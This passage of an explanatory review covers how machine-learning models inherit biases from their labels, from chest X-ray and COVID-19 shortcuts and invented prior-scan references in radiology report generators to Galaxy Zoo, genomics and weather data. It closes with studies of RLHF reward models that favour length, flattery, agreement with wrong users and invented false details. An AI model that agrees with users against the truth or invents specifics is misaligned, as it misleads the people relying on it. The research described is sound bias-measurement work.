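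The case combines a shortcut with an error in the labels. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates was probably real, since most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were bedside scans of patients too unstable to move. But Mount Sinai's software also counted a report as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, whereas the NIH's program discarded uncertain mentions. A network that recognises the hospital can learn that Mount Sinai's reports are labelled positive more readily, and nobody can tell from the labels how much of its higher score for Mount Sinai patients reflects this rather than illness.

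Removing a single cue can help, but researchers must first know which cue to remove. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network not to use whether the X-ray machine was in front of the patient or behind. It classified pneumonia better than a standard network on X-rays from outside hospitals.

### COVID-19 models and the source of the picture

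Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that their models could detect the disease very accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a model to find out how it worked in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). As was usual, they took 408 positive images from a collection of figures in scientific papers and pictures on websites, and all their negative images from ChestX-ray14, so anything that distinguished the two sources also distinguished the two labels. They also built a second dataset using only images from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer such differences.

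Models trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each model on the other dataset, the AUCs were only 0.76 and 0.70. Simpler models showed the same drop. The labels might also have meant different things in the two datasets, because the Spanish ones came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

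DeGrave and colleagues searched for the cues in three ways. Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. They then trained a second kind of network to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones. The network made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the markers and the borders. Both methods only suggest what a model relies on, so the third was to edit the images directly.

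In one test, swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the model's estimate that the negative image showed COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The estimate for the positive image fell only from nearly 100% to 99%, so the model also used other features. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the estimate.

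There is little reason to think the COVID-19 labels were wrong, so this was a shortcut rather than an inherited label error. Testing at another hospital exposed part of the shortcut, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that such a test can miss cues that also work at the new hospital. Their models could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray there. If infection was more common among men at both hospitals, a model could score well by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

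*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, describes tools that test a dataset for particular cues. In these tests, image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their positive Spanish images from one of those three. A dataset can therefore pass tests for two cues and still lead a model to learn a shortcut when it is combined with images from elsewhere.

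### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Models that write whole reports can learn radiologists' writing habits as well as their judgements. Radiologists often compare a new X-ray with earlier ones. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, for 18 words such as "unchanged", "stable" and "previous", and found at least one in 76.3% of them. This slightly overstates how many reports make comparisons, because the search also matched phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine", which describes a condition rather than a change since the last scan.

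The report generators in the study also compared scans with earlier ones that did not exist. One generator's output described the outlines of the heart and the centre of the chest as "stable", and another's stated that an enlarged heart "may have progressed". The radiologists' original statements could all have been true, but they became false when a model repeated them about a patient with no earlier scan, or one whose earlier scan it had not been given. Scoring the model against real reports would not penalise these comparisons, because those reports contain the same phrases.

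Ramesh and colleagues trained a program to delete comparisons and ran it on all 226,759 reports in their version of the collection, which removed 68% of the keywords. They then retrained a report generator on the edited text. For testing, a radiologist and two medical students edited a further set of reports by hand. The retrained generator's output was slightly closer to these in meaning, with its best score on one measure rising from 0.229 to 0.235. Ramesh and colleagues write that it also referred to earlier scans far less often, but they give examples instead of a count.

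Editing can't restore information that the radiologist never wrote down. A reader can't tell from "Heart size is stable" whether the heart is enlarged, so the human editors had to replace the phrase with a description of the heart's current state. The program could only delete words, so it sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", which name a part of the chest without describing it.

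*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) addressed the same fault two years later. GPT-4 edited the training reports, keeping lines that made no comparison with an earlier scan, rewriting those that were partly comparison and removing those that were entirely comparison. Training existing generators to prefer the edited reports reduced the number of lines mentioning invented earlier scans by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, without reducing clinical accuracy. Another option is to give the model the earlier scan for comparison.

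### Newer datasets and models

Researchers still use much of this training data. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review from June 2026, describes ChestX-ray14 as a prominent public dataset whose labels came from keywords in reports. According to *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, a 2025 paper, a single program labelled both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The two datasets together contain about 600,000 images. A model trained on one and tested on the other may appear to pass an independent check while repeating that program's mistakes.

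The 2025 paper develops a replacement that uses language models to read the reports, and tests it on 687 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. Reading the reports more accurately should reduce confusions like the one over emphysema, but it doesn't correct for the radiologists' omissions and differing thresholds, because those are in the reports themselves.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, describes shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use. It adds that the problem isn't limited to COVID-19 or to certain kinds of network, and that more data doesn't necessarily help. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, a review from May 2026, includes models based on 174 and 115 patients that had not been tested at another hospital, as well as models based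 on more patients that had been.

The conditions that produced these faults therefore persist. Reviews like these compare datasets and study designs, so it is harder to tell from them how badly the newest radiology models are affected. Finding out would mean repeating the experiments on current models, for example by swapping the markers or checking reports for comparisons with scans that don't exist.

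### Asking the patient instead of the radiologist

Some researchers have replaced the radiologist's judgement with a different label. Among patients with knee osteoarthritis that radiologists grade as equally severe on X-rays, Black patients report more pain on average than other patients. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the grades don't capture.

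Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested the second possibility by training a neural network to predict a patient's own pain score for each knee from the X-ray. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes the design. The data came from a long-running study of people aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Pierson and colleagues trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and checked it on 1,295 others. The radiologists' standard grade of severity accounted for 9% of the difference in average pain between racial groups, and the network's prediction accounted for 43%.

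This suggests that the X-rays contained information about pain that the standard grade left out. A network trained to reproduce the grade would have learned to leave it out too. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out the study because Pierson and colleagues built their model to reduce a health disparity, whereas most work on fairness looks for disparities that models cause.

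Reported pain can be the quantity itself or another measurement, depending on the decision it informs. A doctor prescribing painkillers wants to know how much the knee hurts, and the patient's answer is about as close to that as anyone can get. A surgeon deciding whether to replace the joint wants to know how much of the pain comes from the joint. For the surgeon, the pain score is a label with its own errors, because it also depends on the patient's mood, sleep, medication and use of the scale.

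Most of those influences don't show on an X-ray of the knee, so the network would average over them, but it could learn any that correlate with a visible feature. If the X-rays revealed a patient's race, even indirectly, the network could learn that one group reports more pain for reasons outside the knee. Its predictions would then account for part of the racial gap in pain without the network having found any damage. Comparing the two knees of one person helps separate these explanations, because the person's race, mood and reporting habits are the same for both.

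### When cost stands in for illness

Replacing a professional judgement with a hospital record can also introduce error. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm used patients' records, not images. The health systems wanted to know how ill a patient was likely to be, but the label was how much the patient's care would cost.

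Costs usually rise with illness, since sicker people need more treatment. But Black patients in the US have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. An algorithm that predicts costs correctly will therefore give the Black patients lower scores. Leaving race out of the input doesn't prevent this, because low past spending is a good predictor of low future spending.

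Such an algorithm can look accurate for both groups when checked against actual costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing patients' scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in their records. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

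The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of records with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to try a label that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

A chronic condition enters the record only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so counting chronic conditions may still make people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are.

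## Known instrument biases in astronomy, genomics and weather forecasting

Most evidence about an illness comes from the same doctors and hospitals that produce the labels, so it is hard to measure how biased their records are. In some other fields, researchers have measured the bias in their data independently, so they can check whether a model has learned it and sometimes remove it.

### Which way galaxies turn

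Galaxy Zoo is a website where volunteers classify photographs of galaxies. When it opened in July 2007, it had almost 900,000 galaxies and six buttons. Volunteers used two of the buttons to record whether a spiral galaxy's arms wind clockwise (Z-wise) or anticlockwise (S-wise). About 39 people voted on each galaxy.

If the universe has no preferred direction, S-wise and Z-wise galaxies should be about equally common. But Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, counted 18,471 S-wise galaxies and 17,100 Z-wise ones among those where more than 80% of voters agreed. That gap is over seven times what chance would typically produce, so either S-wise galaxies really are more common or the volunteers were more likely to classify galaxies as S-wise.

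To test whether the excess of S-wise galaxies was real or came from the volunteers' preference for S, Land and colleagues showed volunteers ordinary and mirrored images of 91,303 galaxies. They collected both sets of votes over the same weeks, because the volunteers' behaviour changed from month to month. Mirroring turns an S into a Z, so a real S-wise excess would become a Z-wise excess in the mirrored images, whereas if the volunteers preferred S, their votes would still favour it.

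If a is the real excess and b is the volunteers' preference, the gap between S-wise and Z-wise votes should be b + a for ordinary images and b − a for mirrored ones. The measured gaps were 0.51 and 0.30 percentage points of all votes. Solving the two equations gives a preference of about 0.40 points and a real excess of about 0.11, which is small enough to be chance. In a smaller random sample, Land and colleagues counted only the galaxies that passed the 80% threshold both before and after mirroring, and found 739 of each kind.

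The test could not rule out a small real excess. Land and colleagues put the upper limit at 2.1% of the spirals, compared with the 3.9% gap in the original count. The test also did not show why the volunteers favoured S. The preference could come from a quirk of human vision or of the website's design.

Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, traced the extra S votes to galaxies where it was unclear whether any arms were visible. Volunteers who chose a direction for these galaxies leaned slightly towards S, which took votes from the "elliptical" and "edge-on" buttons. Volunteers almost never disagreed about a galaxy's direction, so they were not mistaking Z for S.

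Hayes and colleagues confirmed this by replacing each of the volunteers' two decisions with software. One program traced the arms to find their direction, and its answer reversed, as it should, in all but 5 of 29,250 mirrored images. A second program learned from the votes to predict how many people would see a spiral of either kind, using only measurements that contain no information about direction. The table shows the results when at least half the votes, real or predicted, were for a spiral.

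| Who decided that it was a spiral | Who decided its direction | S-wise | Z-wise | Gap, as a multiple of typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Volunteers | 25,625 | 24,572 | 4.7 |
| Volunteers | Software | 25,417 | 24,780 | 2.8 |
| Software | Volunteers | 19,829 | 19,743 | 0.4 |
| Software | Software | 19,800 | 19,772 | 0.1 |

Much of the gap remained when a program replaced the volunteers in judging direction, but the gap disappeared when a second program replaced them in deciding which galaxies were spirals. The second program was trained on biased votes but did not reproduce the bias, because its input contained no information about which way the arms turned.

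### Networks trained on the votes

A network that has to report a galaxy's spin direction needs that information in its input, so Jia, Zhu and Pen (2022), in *Galaxy Spin Classification I*, designed a network that cannot favour either direction. It scores each image for Z-wise arms, then scores the mirrored image for Z-wise arms to get the original's S-wise score. Any tendency to miss faint Z-wise arms therefore applies equally to S-wise ones. Jia and colleagues explain that the network learns the average of the volunteers' thresholds for recognising Z-wise and S-wise spirals.

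In Jia and colleagues' sample, the volunteers' votes gave 37,022 S-wise and 35,068 Z-wise galaxies. The network, trained on those votes, found 35,667 and 35,327, a gap that could easily be chance. But when the researchers gave it sharper images of the same galaxies, the gap widened, with 45,432 S-wise and 44,362 Z-wise. They think this was because they had used the votes to choose the sample, leaving out most galaxies that few volunteers had recognised as spirals. Slightly more of those would have been Z-wise. The counts were again nearly equal on a sample chosen without the votes.

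An ordinary network could learn the volunteers' preference, since the direction of the arms is visible in the image. In *Deep learning from the crowd*, Sucar, del Burgo and Serrano-Pérez (2026) trained one on the uncorrected votes, with separate categories for the two directions. It disagreed with the volunteers on only 12 of 1,837 test images where they had been unanimous. The volunteers also supplied the test labels, so this result can't show whether the network learned their preference, but running the network on mirrored images would.

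A few astronomers still argue that the asymmetry is real. *The distribution of galaxy rotation in JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey* (2025) reports that 158 galaxies in one small patch of sky rotate in the opposite direction to the Milky Way and 105 in the same direction. A year earlier, *No evidence for anisotropy in galaxy spin directions* (2024) found no good evidence of a preferred direction in a reanalysis of seven datasets, including four that had led to claims of one. It attributes those claims to unsuitable statistics.

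### Why distant galaxies look smoother

Galaxy Zoo has a second bias, which affects the choice between a smooth galaxy and one with a disc or spiral arms. Distant galaxies look small and blurred, which hides any spiral arms, so volunteers vote "smooth". Bamford, Nichol and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, expect professional astronomers to make the same mistake to some extent.

One way to isolate this bias is to change a galaxy's apparent distance. Willett and colleagues (2016), in *Galaxy Zoo*, used software to make images of nearby galaxies look as they would from much further away, then had volunteers classify them. Since the galaxies were the same, any changes in the votes had to come from the images.

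*Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning* (Medina-Rosales, Cabrera-Vives and Miller, 2023) tested whether a neural network inherits the bias. It measured how much the share of "smooth" labels changes with image sharpness among otherwise similar galaxies. A score of zero means the share doesn't change.

| Source of the classifications | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' votes | 0.370 |
| Network trained on those votes | 0.378 |
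| Votes after an existing statistical correction | 0.311 |
| Network trained on the corrected votes | 0.326 |
| Network trained on the original votes, with the bias included in its loss | 0.287 |

The ordinary network reproduced essentially all of the bias. It also agreed with the volunteers on 92% of galaxies.

For the last row, Medina-Rosales and colleagues assumed that volunteers never mistake a smooth galaxy for a disc, and that the chance of the opposite mistake depends on sharpness:

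P(labelled smooth | really a disc) = exp(−α² / 2θ²)

Here α is the galaxy's apparent size divided by the width of the image's blur, and θ is a constant, estimated as 11.25. A disc with α equal to 11.25 has a 61% chance of being labelled "smooth", and one with twice that α has a 14% chance. During training, the network estimates the true shape, and the formula converts that estimate into a prediction of the label. Suppose the network gives a galaxy with α equal to 11.25 a 90% chance of being a disc. The predicted chance of a "smooth" label is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.65, so a "smooth" label is little reason to change the estimate. After training, the network classifies new images using only its estimate of the true shape.

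Estimating θ required assuming that discs are equally common at every level of sharpness. The bias score depends on a similar assumption, so it is a weak test of the method. Better evidence comes from sharp Hubble Space Telescope pictures of 11 galaxies that the method relabelled from "smooth" to "disc". Eight clearly had spiral arms, and the other three were uncertain.

Some models inherit less of this bias. In *Systematic Labeling Bias in Galaxy Morphologies*, Cabrera-Vives and Miller (2018) found that models trained on measurements such as colour and concentration were significantly less biased than human classifiers, even when the training labels were biased. Those measurements may contain less information about how blurred the picture is.

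The bias still affects current catalogues. Zoobot, Galaxy Zoo's network, classified 380,111 galaxies from the Euclid space telescope, and *Euclid* (2026) describes its outputs as predictions of how volunteers would vote. To count spiral arms in this catalogue, *Galaxy Spiral Arm Count vs. Concentration and Mass* (2026) had to scale down Zoobot's predicted votes for two arms in more distant galaxies to keep the two-armed share at 65%. The correction moved many galaxies into the three-armed group, although some may have four or more arms.

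Corrections like this assume that galaxies are much the same at every distance. That assumption fails over large distances, because the light left the furthest galaxies when they were much younger. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) left the votes for its distant galaxies uncorrected for this reason, and because about a fifth of the distance estimates had failed. Corrections can also go too far, and *Overlap Zoo Beta* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that one of them reversed the original trend.

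### Enzymes that prefer certain DNA sequences

Most of the DNA in a cell is tightly packed, but some stretches are open. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short sequences in the open DNA and help control which genes are active. Biologists want to know which stretches are open and where these proteins bind.

In ATAC-seq, researchers add an enzyme, Tn5, which cuts mainly open DNA, and count the cuts at each position. A bound protein shields the DNA beneath it and leaves a gap in the cuts, called a footprint. DNase-seq is a similar method that uses the enzyme DNase-I. Both enzymes cut some sequences more readily than others, so a model that predicts cuts from the DNA sequence can learn the enzyme's preference.

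Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) found in *ChromBPNet* that ordinary networks learn the cutting enzyme's sequence preferences. Several of the sequences that most influenced a network's predictions of where cuts would fall matched no known transcription factor but closely resembled the ones Tn5 prefers. The effect was much weaker for DNase-I, and neither enzyme's preference affected the predicted total number of cuts in an open region.

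Their model, ChromBPNet, separates the preference in three steps:

1. A small network trains on cuts in closed DNA. Transcription factors rarely bind there, so the pattern of cuts mostly reflects the enzyme. The researchers check that this network has not learned any transcription factor's sequence.
2. They freeze the small network and train a larger one alongside it, so that the two together predict the cuts in both open and closed DNA.
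3. They disconnect the small network and use only the larger one's predictions.

*DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models* explains how the two networks combine. Each network gives every position a score, and the model adds the scores before converting them to probabilities, which in effect multiplies the two networks' preferences. Suppose two positions are equally open, but Tn5 cuts the first four times as readily, so the first gets 80% of the cuts. The small network already accounts for this four-to-one ratio, so the larger network learns to score the positions equally and, used alone, predicts 50% for each.

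Pampari and colleagues tested the correction on cells that do not produce GATA proteins, so there should be no footprint at the sequence these proteins bind. The uncorrected predictions contained a footprint identical to the small network's prediction for the enzyme alone, and the correction removed it.

They also compared ATAC-seq with DNase-seq in the same cell type. On a scale where zero means identical patterns of cuts, the raw measurements differed by 0.81. Predictions from models trained separately on each method differed by 0.58 before correction and 0.26 after it. The drop to 0.58 came from smoothing out sparse data, and the drop to 0.26 came from removing the enzymes' preferences. The corrected predictions still depend partly on the instrument, since DNase-seq footprints were narrower, probably because DNase-I is a smaller enzyme.

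When Pampari and colleagues trained the small network on purified DNA with no proteins attached, instead of closed DNA in a cell, the correction was incomplete and introduced a false preference for sequences rich in the bases G and C. The enzyme apparently behaves differently when DNA is packed inside a cell. Two older methods, which correct the data before training, also removed only part of the bias.

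Other biologists now use the method widely. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* describes 1,015 ChromBPNet models covering 203 cell types. The researchers first confirmed that their small network had learned the sequences preferred by Tn5 and none of those preferred by transcription factors.

### Rainfall in weather forecasts

Many AI weather forecasters learn from ERA5, a *reanalysis* produced by the European weather centre, ECMWF. A reanalysis combines past observations with a physics model to reconstruct the weather everywhere on a regular grid. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) notes that observations constrain ERA5's rainfall poorly. Its rainfall values therefore depend heavily on the physics model, which can only approximate processes as small as individual clouds.

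As a result, ERA5 has too much drizzle and too little heavy rain, as comparisons with rain gauges and satellites have shown. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that it rains about twice as often in ERA5 as in several satellite records of the tropics, and that ERA5 underestimates rain from large tropical storm systems by 25% to 34%.

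AI forecasters trained on ERA5 make the same two errors, but the labels may not be the only cause. Squared loss also blurs a forecast when a storm's position is uncertain, which turns heavy rain into drizzle. To isolate the effect of the labels, Schmitt and colleagues retrained AIFS-CRPS, an ECMWF forecaster that uses a different loss to reduce blurring. Their new model, Laxmi, keeps the network design, the loss and the other ERA5 variables, but replaces ERA5's rainfall with satellite estimates from the IMERG dataset.

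Laxmi forecast more than 50 mm of rain in a day 68% as often as IMERG recorded it, compared with about 30% for both AIFS-CRPS and ECMWF's physics model. The labels were therefore responsible for much of the shortage of heavy rain, though Laxmi still forecast too little. It never forecast more than 300 mm in a day, whereas the physics model did so about 10% as often as IMERG recorded it. Laxmi also reduced the excess of drizzle by a third, and its overall error was 19% lower than that of AIFS-CRPS one day ahead and 3% lower ten days ahead.

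These scores probably overstate the improvement in real forecasts, because Schmitt and colleagues tested Laxmi against IMERG, the source of its training labels. IMERG has some independent support, as it ranks as the best global satellite dataset in comparisons with radar and rain gauges. But *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), a study of the Indian monsoon, found that IMERG's errors are smaller than ERA5's but follow a similar geographical pattern. Switching to satellite labels can't remove an error that the two sources share. Scoring Laxmi and AIFS-CRPS against gauges that neither had trained on would give a fairer comparison.

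Many tests score forecasts against ERA5. *AIMIP Phase 1* does this for AI models trained only on ERA5, while acknowledging ERA5's faults. *WeatherReal* (2024) instead tests forecasts against weather station measurements.

### Forecasting without a reanalysis

Laxmi replaces only the rainfall labels. It still starts each forecast from ERA5's description of the atmosphere and learns temperature, wind and humidity from ERA5, so it can inherit errors in those variables. An earlier model, *AtmoRep* (2023), took a similar approach with radar measurements of rain. Its predicted rainfall matched the radar better than ERA5's did, but the heaviest rain it predicted was still too light.

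A more radical option is to learn everything from observations. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (2024) proposed a network that learns to predict future instrument readings from past ones, without a physics model or reanalysis at any stage. Its early results covered only short-range forecasts. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, such systems still lagged well behind the physics-based forecasts that weather services use, while AI models trained on reanalyses had overtaken those forecasts. It develops a regional system that learns from local observations, which could suit weather services that can't afford their own physics model.

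Part of the difficulty is estimating the current state of the atmosphere from scattered readings. *HealDA* (2026) points out that even the best forecasting models trained on ERA5 depend on conventional physics-based methods for their starting conditions. Reanalysis labels contain the physics model's errors, but also its information about how the atmosphere behaves where nobody took a measurement. A system that doesn't use reanalysis has neither, and must instead handle the errors of each satellite and weather station.

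### What made each bias removable

Each correction needed a fact from outside the dataset. For the galaxies' direction, the fact was that mirroring an image reverses the arms but doesn't change the volunteers' preference. This is the strongest of the three cases because it requires neither a theory of why people favour S nor a trusted second measurement. Jia and colleagues could build the symmetry into a network without knowing the size of the bias, but few quantities have such a symmetry.

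ChromBPNet relied on a control experiment using DNA where the enzyme was active but transcription factors were mostly absent. A control is useful only if the measurement process behaves the same way in it as elsewhere, and it did not with purified DNA.

Forecasters had a second source of rainfall data. A second source is often the easiest remedy to find, but it replaces one set of errors with another. It works best when it is more accurate than the first and its errors have different causes.

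The distance bias has been harder to remove. Astronomers can blur images of nearby galaxies to see how volunteers would classify the same kinds of galaxy from far away, but they can't use this method to see how volunteers misjudge kinds of galaxy that existed only in the distant past.

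## Reward models and the habits of raters

Astronomers exposed the Galaxy Zoo volunteers' preference by mirroring the pictures. Written answers can't be mirrored, but researchers can make an answer longer or more flattering without changing its content and see how a reward model's score changes. Such experiments have found many scoring patterns that have little to do with quality. Some come from the raters whose choices the model learned from, and others from the model itself.

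### From choices to scores

To turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Solving for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A)))

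The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A.

For each comparison, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose many raters compare the same two answers and a share p of them choose A. If the model's scores imply a probability s, its average loss is

−p ln(s) − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

This loss changes at the rate s − p as the gap between the scores widens, so it is lowest where s equals p. The gap that minimizes the loss is therefore the log-odds of the raters' actual choices. In practice, a pair often gets only one judgement, so the model has to pool evidence from similar pairs.

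Quality does not appear anywhere in this calculation. If raters choose by quality plus a habit, q + h, then the log-odds equal the gap in q + h, and the best-fitting scores are

r = q + h + c

where c is a constant that can differ between questions, because raters only compare answers to the same question.

Suppose every rater unknowingly gives answers a bonus of 0.3 for each 100 words. Answer A is 200 words longer than answer B and 0.4 worse. Without the bonus, raters would choose A 40% of the time. A's extra length adds 0.6, which changes the gap from −0.4 to +0.2, so raters choose A 55% of the time and the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher. Hiring more raters with the same habit would only make the estimate of that 55% more precise.

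Opposite habits among raters mostly cancel out. If half the raters gave long answers this bonus and the other half gave them an equal penalty, A would win 55% of the time with the first group and 27% with the second, or 41% overall. The reward model would learn a gap of −0.37, close to the true −0.4.

Whether a habit counts as an error depends on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on their judgements. When raters stand in for the developers, a liking for long answers is an error if the developers don't share it. When they give evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, the habit is an error if it leads them to judge the fact wrongly. When they are a representative group with the authority to decide how the system should behave, their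 liking for long answers may simply be their decision. Coyne recommends splitting the raters' task into separate questions and choosing a role for each. Researchers often avoid the issue by testing reward models on questions with a correct answer.

### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters' preference for length was among the first habits that researchers documented. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Singhal and colleagues that found a correlation between answer length and raters' choices in training datasets. Sharma and colleagues found that reward models often gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user than to correct ones. Developers responded by choosing their training data more carefully.

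*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this had worked, using five openly available reward models. Four were recent and did well on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The fifth was a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project.

The test for length bias used school maths problems, because an answer can become much longer and still be correct. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180 and a padded correct one of about 480. An unbiased reward model should score the short and padded correct answers above the wrong one equally often. The 2023 model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it scored most of the padded correct answers above the wrong ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers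 had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

The models also tended to give lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, even though some doubt is appropriate when an answer is wrong. They were also sensitive to the order of multiple-choice options, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions.

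Fein and colleagues tested for agreement by taking questions that each reward model got right on its own and adding a user's suggested answer. The table shows how often each model favoured the user's answer.

| Reward model | When the user was wrong | When the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
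| Skywork, built on Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, from 2023 | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Each model had ranked the right answer first before the user suggested anything, so the wrong suggestion changed the result. It led even the best model to rank the wrong answer first on nearly a quarter of the questions.

Scores also depended slightly on whether an answer's wording was typical of a particular language model. The correlation averaged about 0.1, but for some pairs of reward model and language model it was between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, either positive or negative.

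Fein and colleagues then tried to remove these patterns without retraining. For hedging, they averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents hedging. For each new answer, they subtracted the part of the activations along this direction before the model computed the answer's score. They did the same for length and for position.

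This reduced all three biases in most of the models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three corrections together. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to everyday requests, the length correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04. But the method could not reduce agreement with wrong users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

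Tests like these find only the habits somebody thought to look for. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads a set of answers with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score. Other language models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature. The search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but make the answer worse according to an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then generates variations on those features and repeats the process.

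Wang and colleagues ran this search on the Llama-based Skywork model, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new questions. The oddest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics, which the search found by chance after a sampled answer contained a typo.

More worryingly, when users asked about events that had never happened, the model gave higher scores to answers with specific false details, though the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time. Some preferences also depended on the topic. Formatting an answer as a list raised its score when users wanted a how-to guide, but made no difference across a broad mix of questions.

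### Which errors come from the raters

Neither study shows where the errors came from, because neither compared the reward models with raters. Fein and colleagues mostly used correct answers as their standard, and Wang and colleagues used an AI judge. Raters seem unlikely to choose triple spaces, so that preference probably arose in the model. The preference for invented details could have come from raters, since a rater who doesn't check the facts may well find such details convincing.

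A reward model can learn the wrong thing even when its raters judge correctly. Suppose they correctly choose answers by experts, and those answers tend to contain technical terms. If the data include few experts who write plainly, the model may learn to reward jargon. This is a shortcut, like recognising photos of horses by a watermark. A reward model also usually starts as a pretrained language model, and what it learned in pretraining can affect its scores where the raters' choices provide little guidance.

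Bharadwaj and colleagues separated the two sources most directly, by having people and reward models compare the same pairs of answers. They used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that one version had more of a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. The four reward models were all trained on the same preference dataset.

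On average, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated features, with a correlation of −0.12 between a feature and their choices. For the reward models the correlation was +0.36. The results differed by feature:

- **Lists.** The reward models favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed with them. In a sample of the training data, raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. This looks like a real habit of raters, though lists may also make answers easier to read.
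- **Jargon and vagueness.** The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. Raters in the training data had chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time, and jargon there could occur together with real expertise. The models seem to have turned a weak association into a strong preference.
- **Flattery.** The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did. Commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

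The comparison is imperfect because the people who judged the altered pairs had not labelled the training data, and because a feature may be more noticeable when it is the only difference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, mostly because of improvements on jargon and vagueness. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the models had not favoured the feature more often than people did. Training against a feature can therefore do harm where a model has learned its raters' preference for that feature without exaggerating it.

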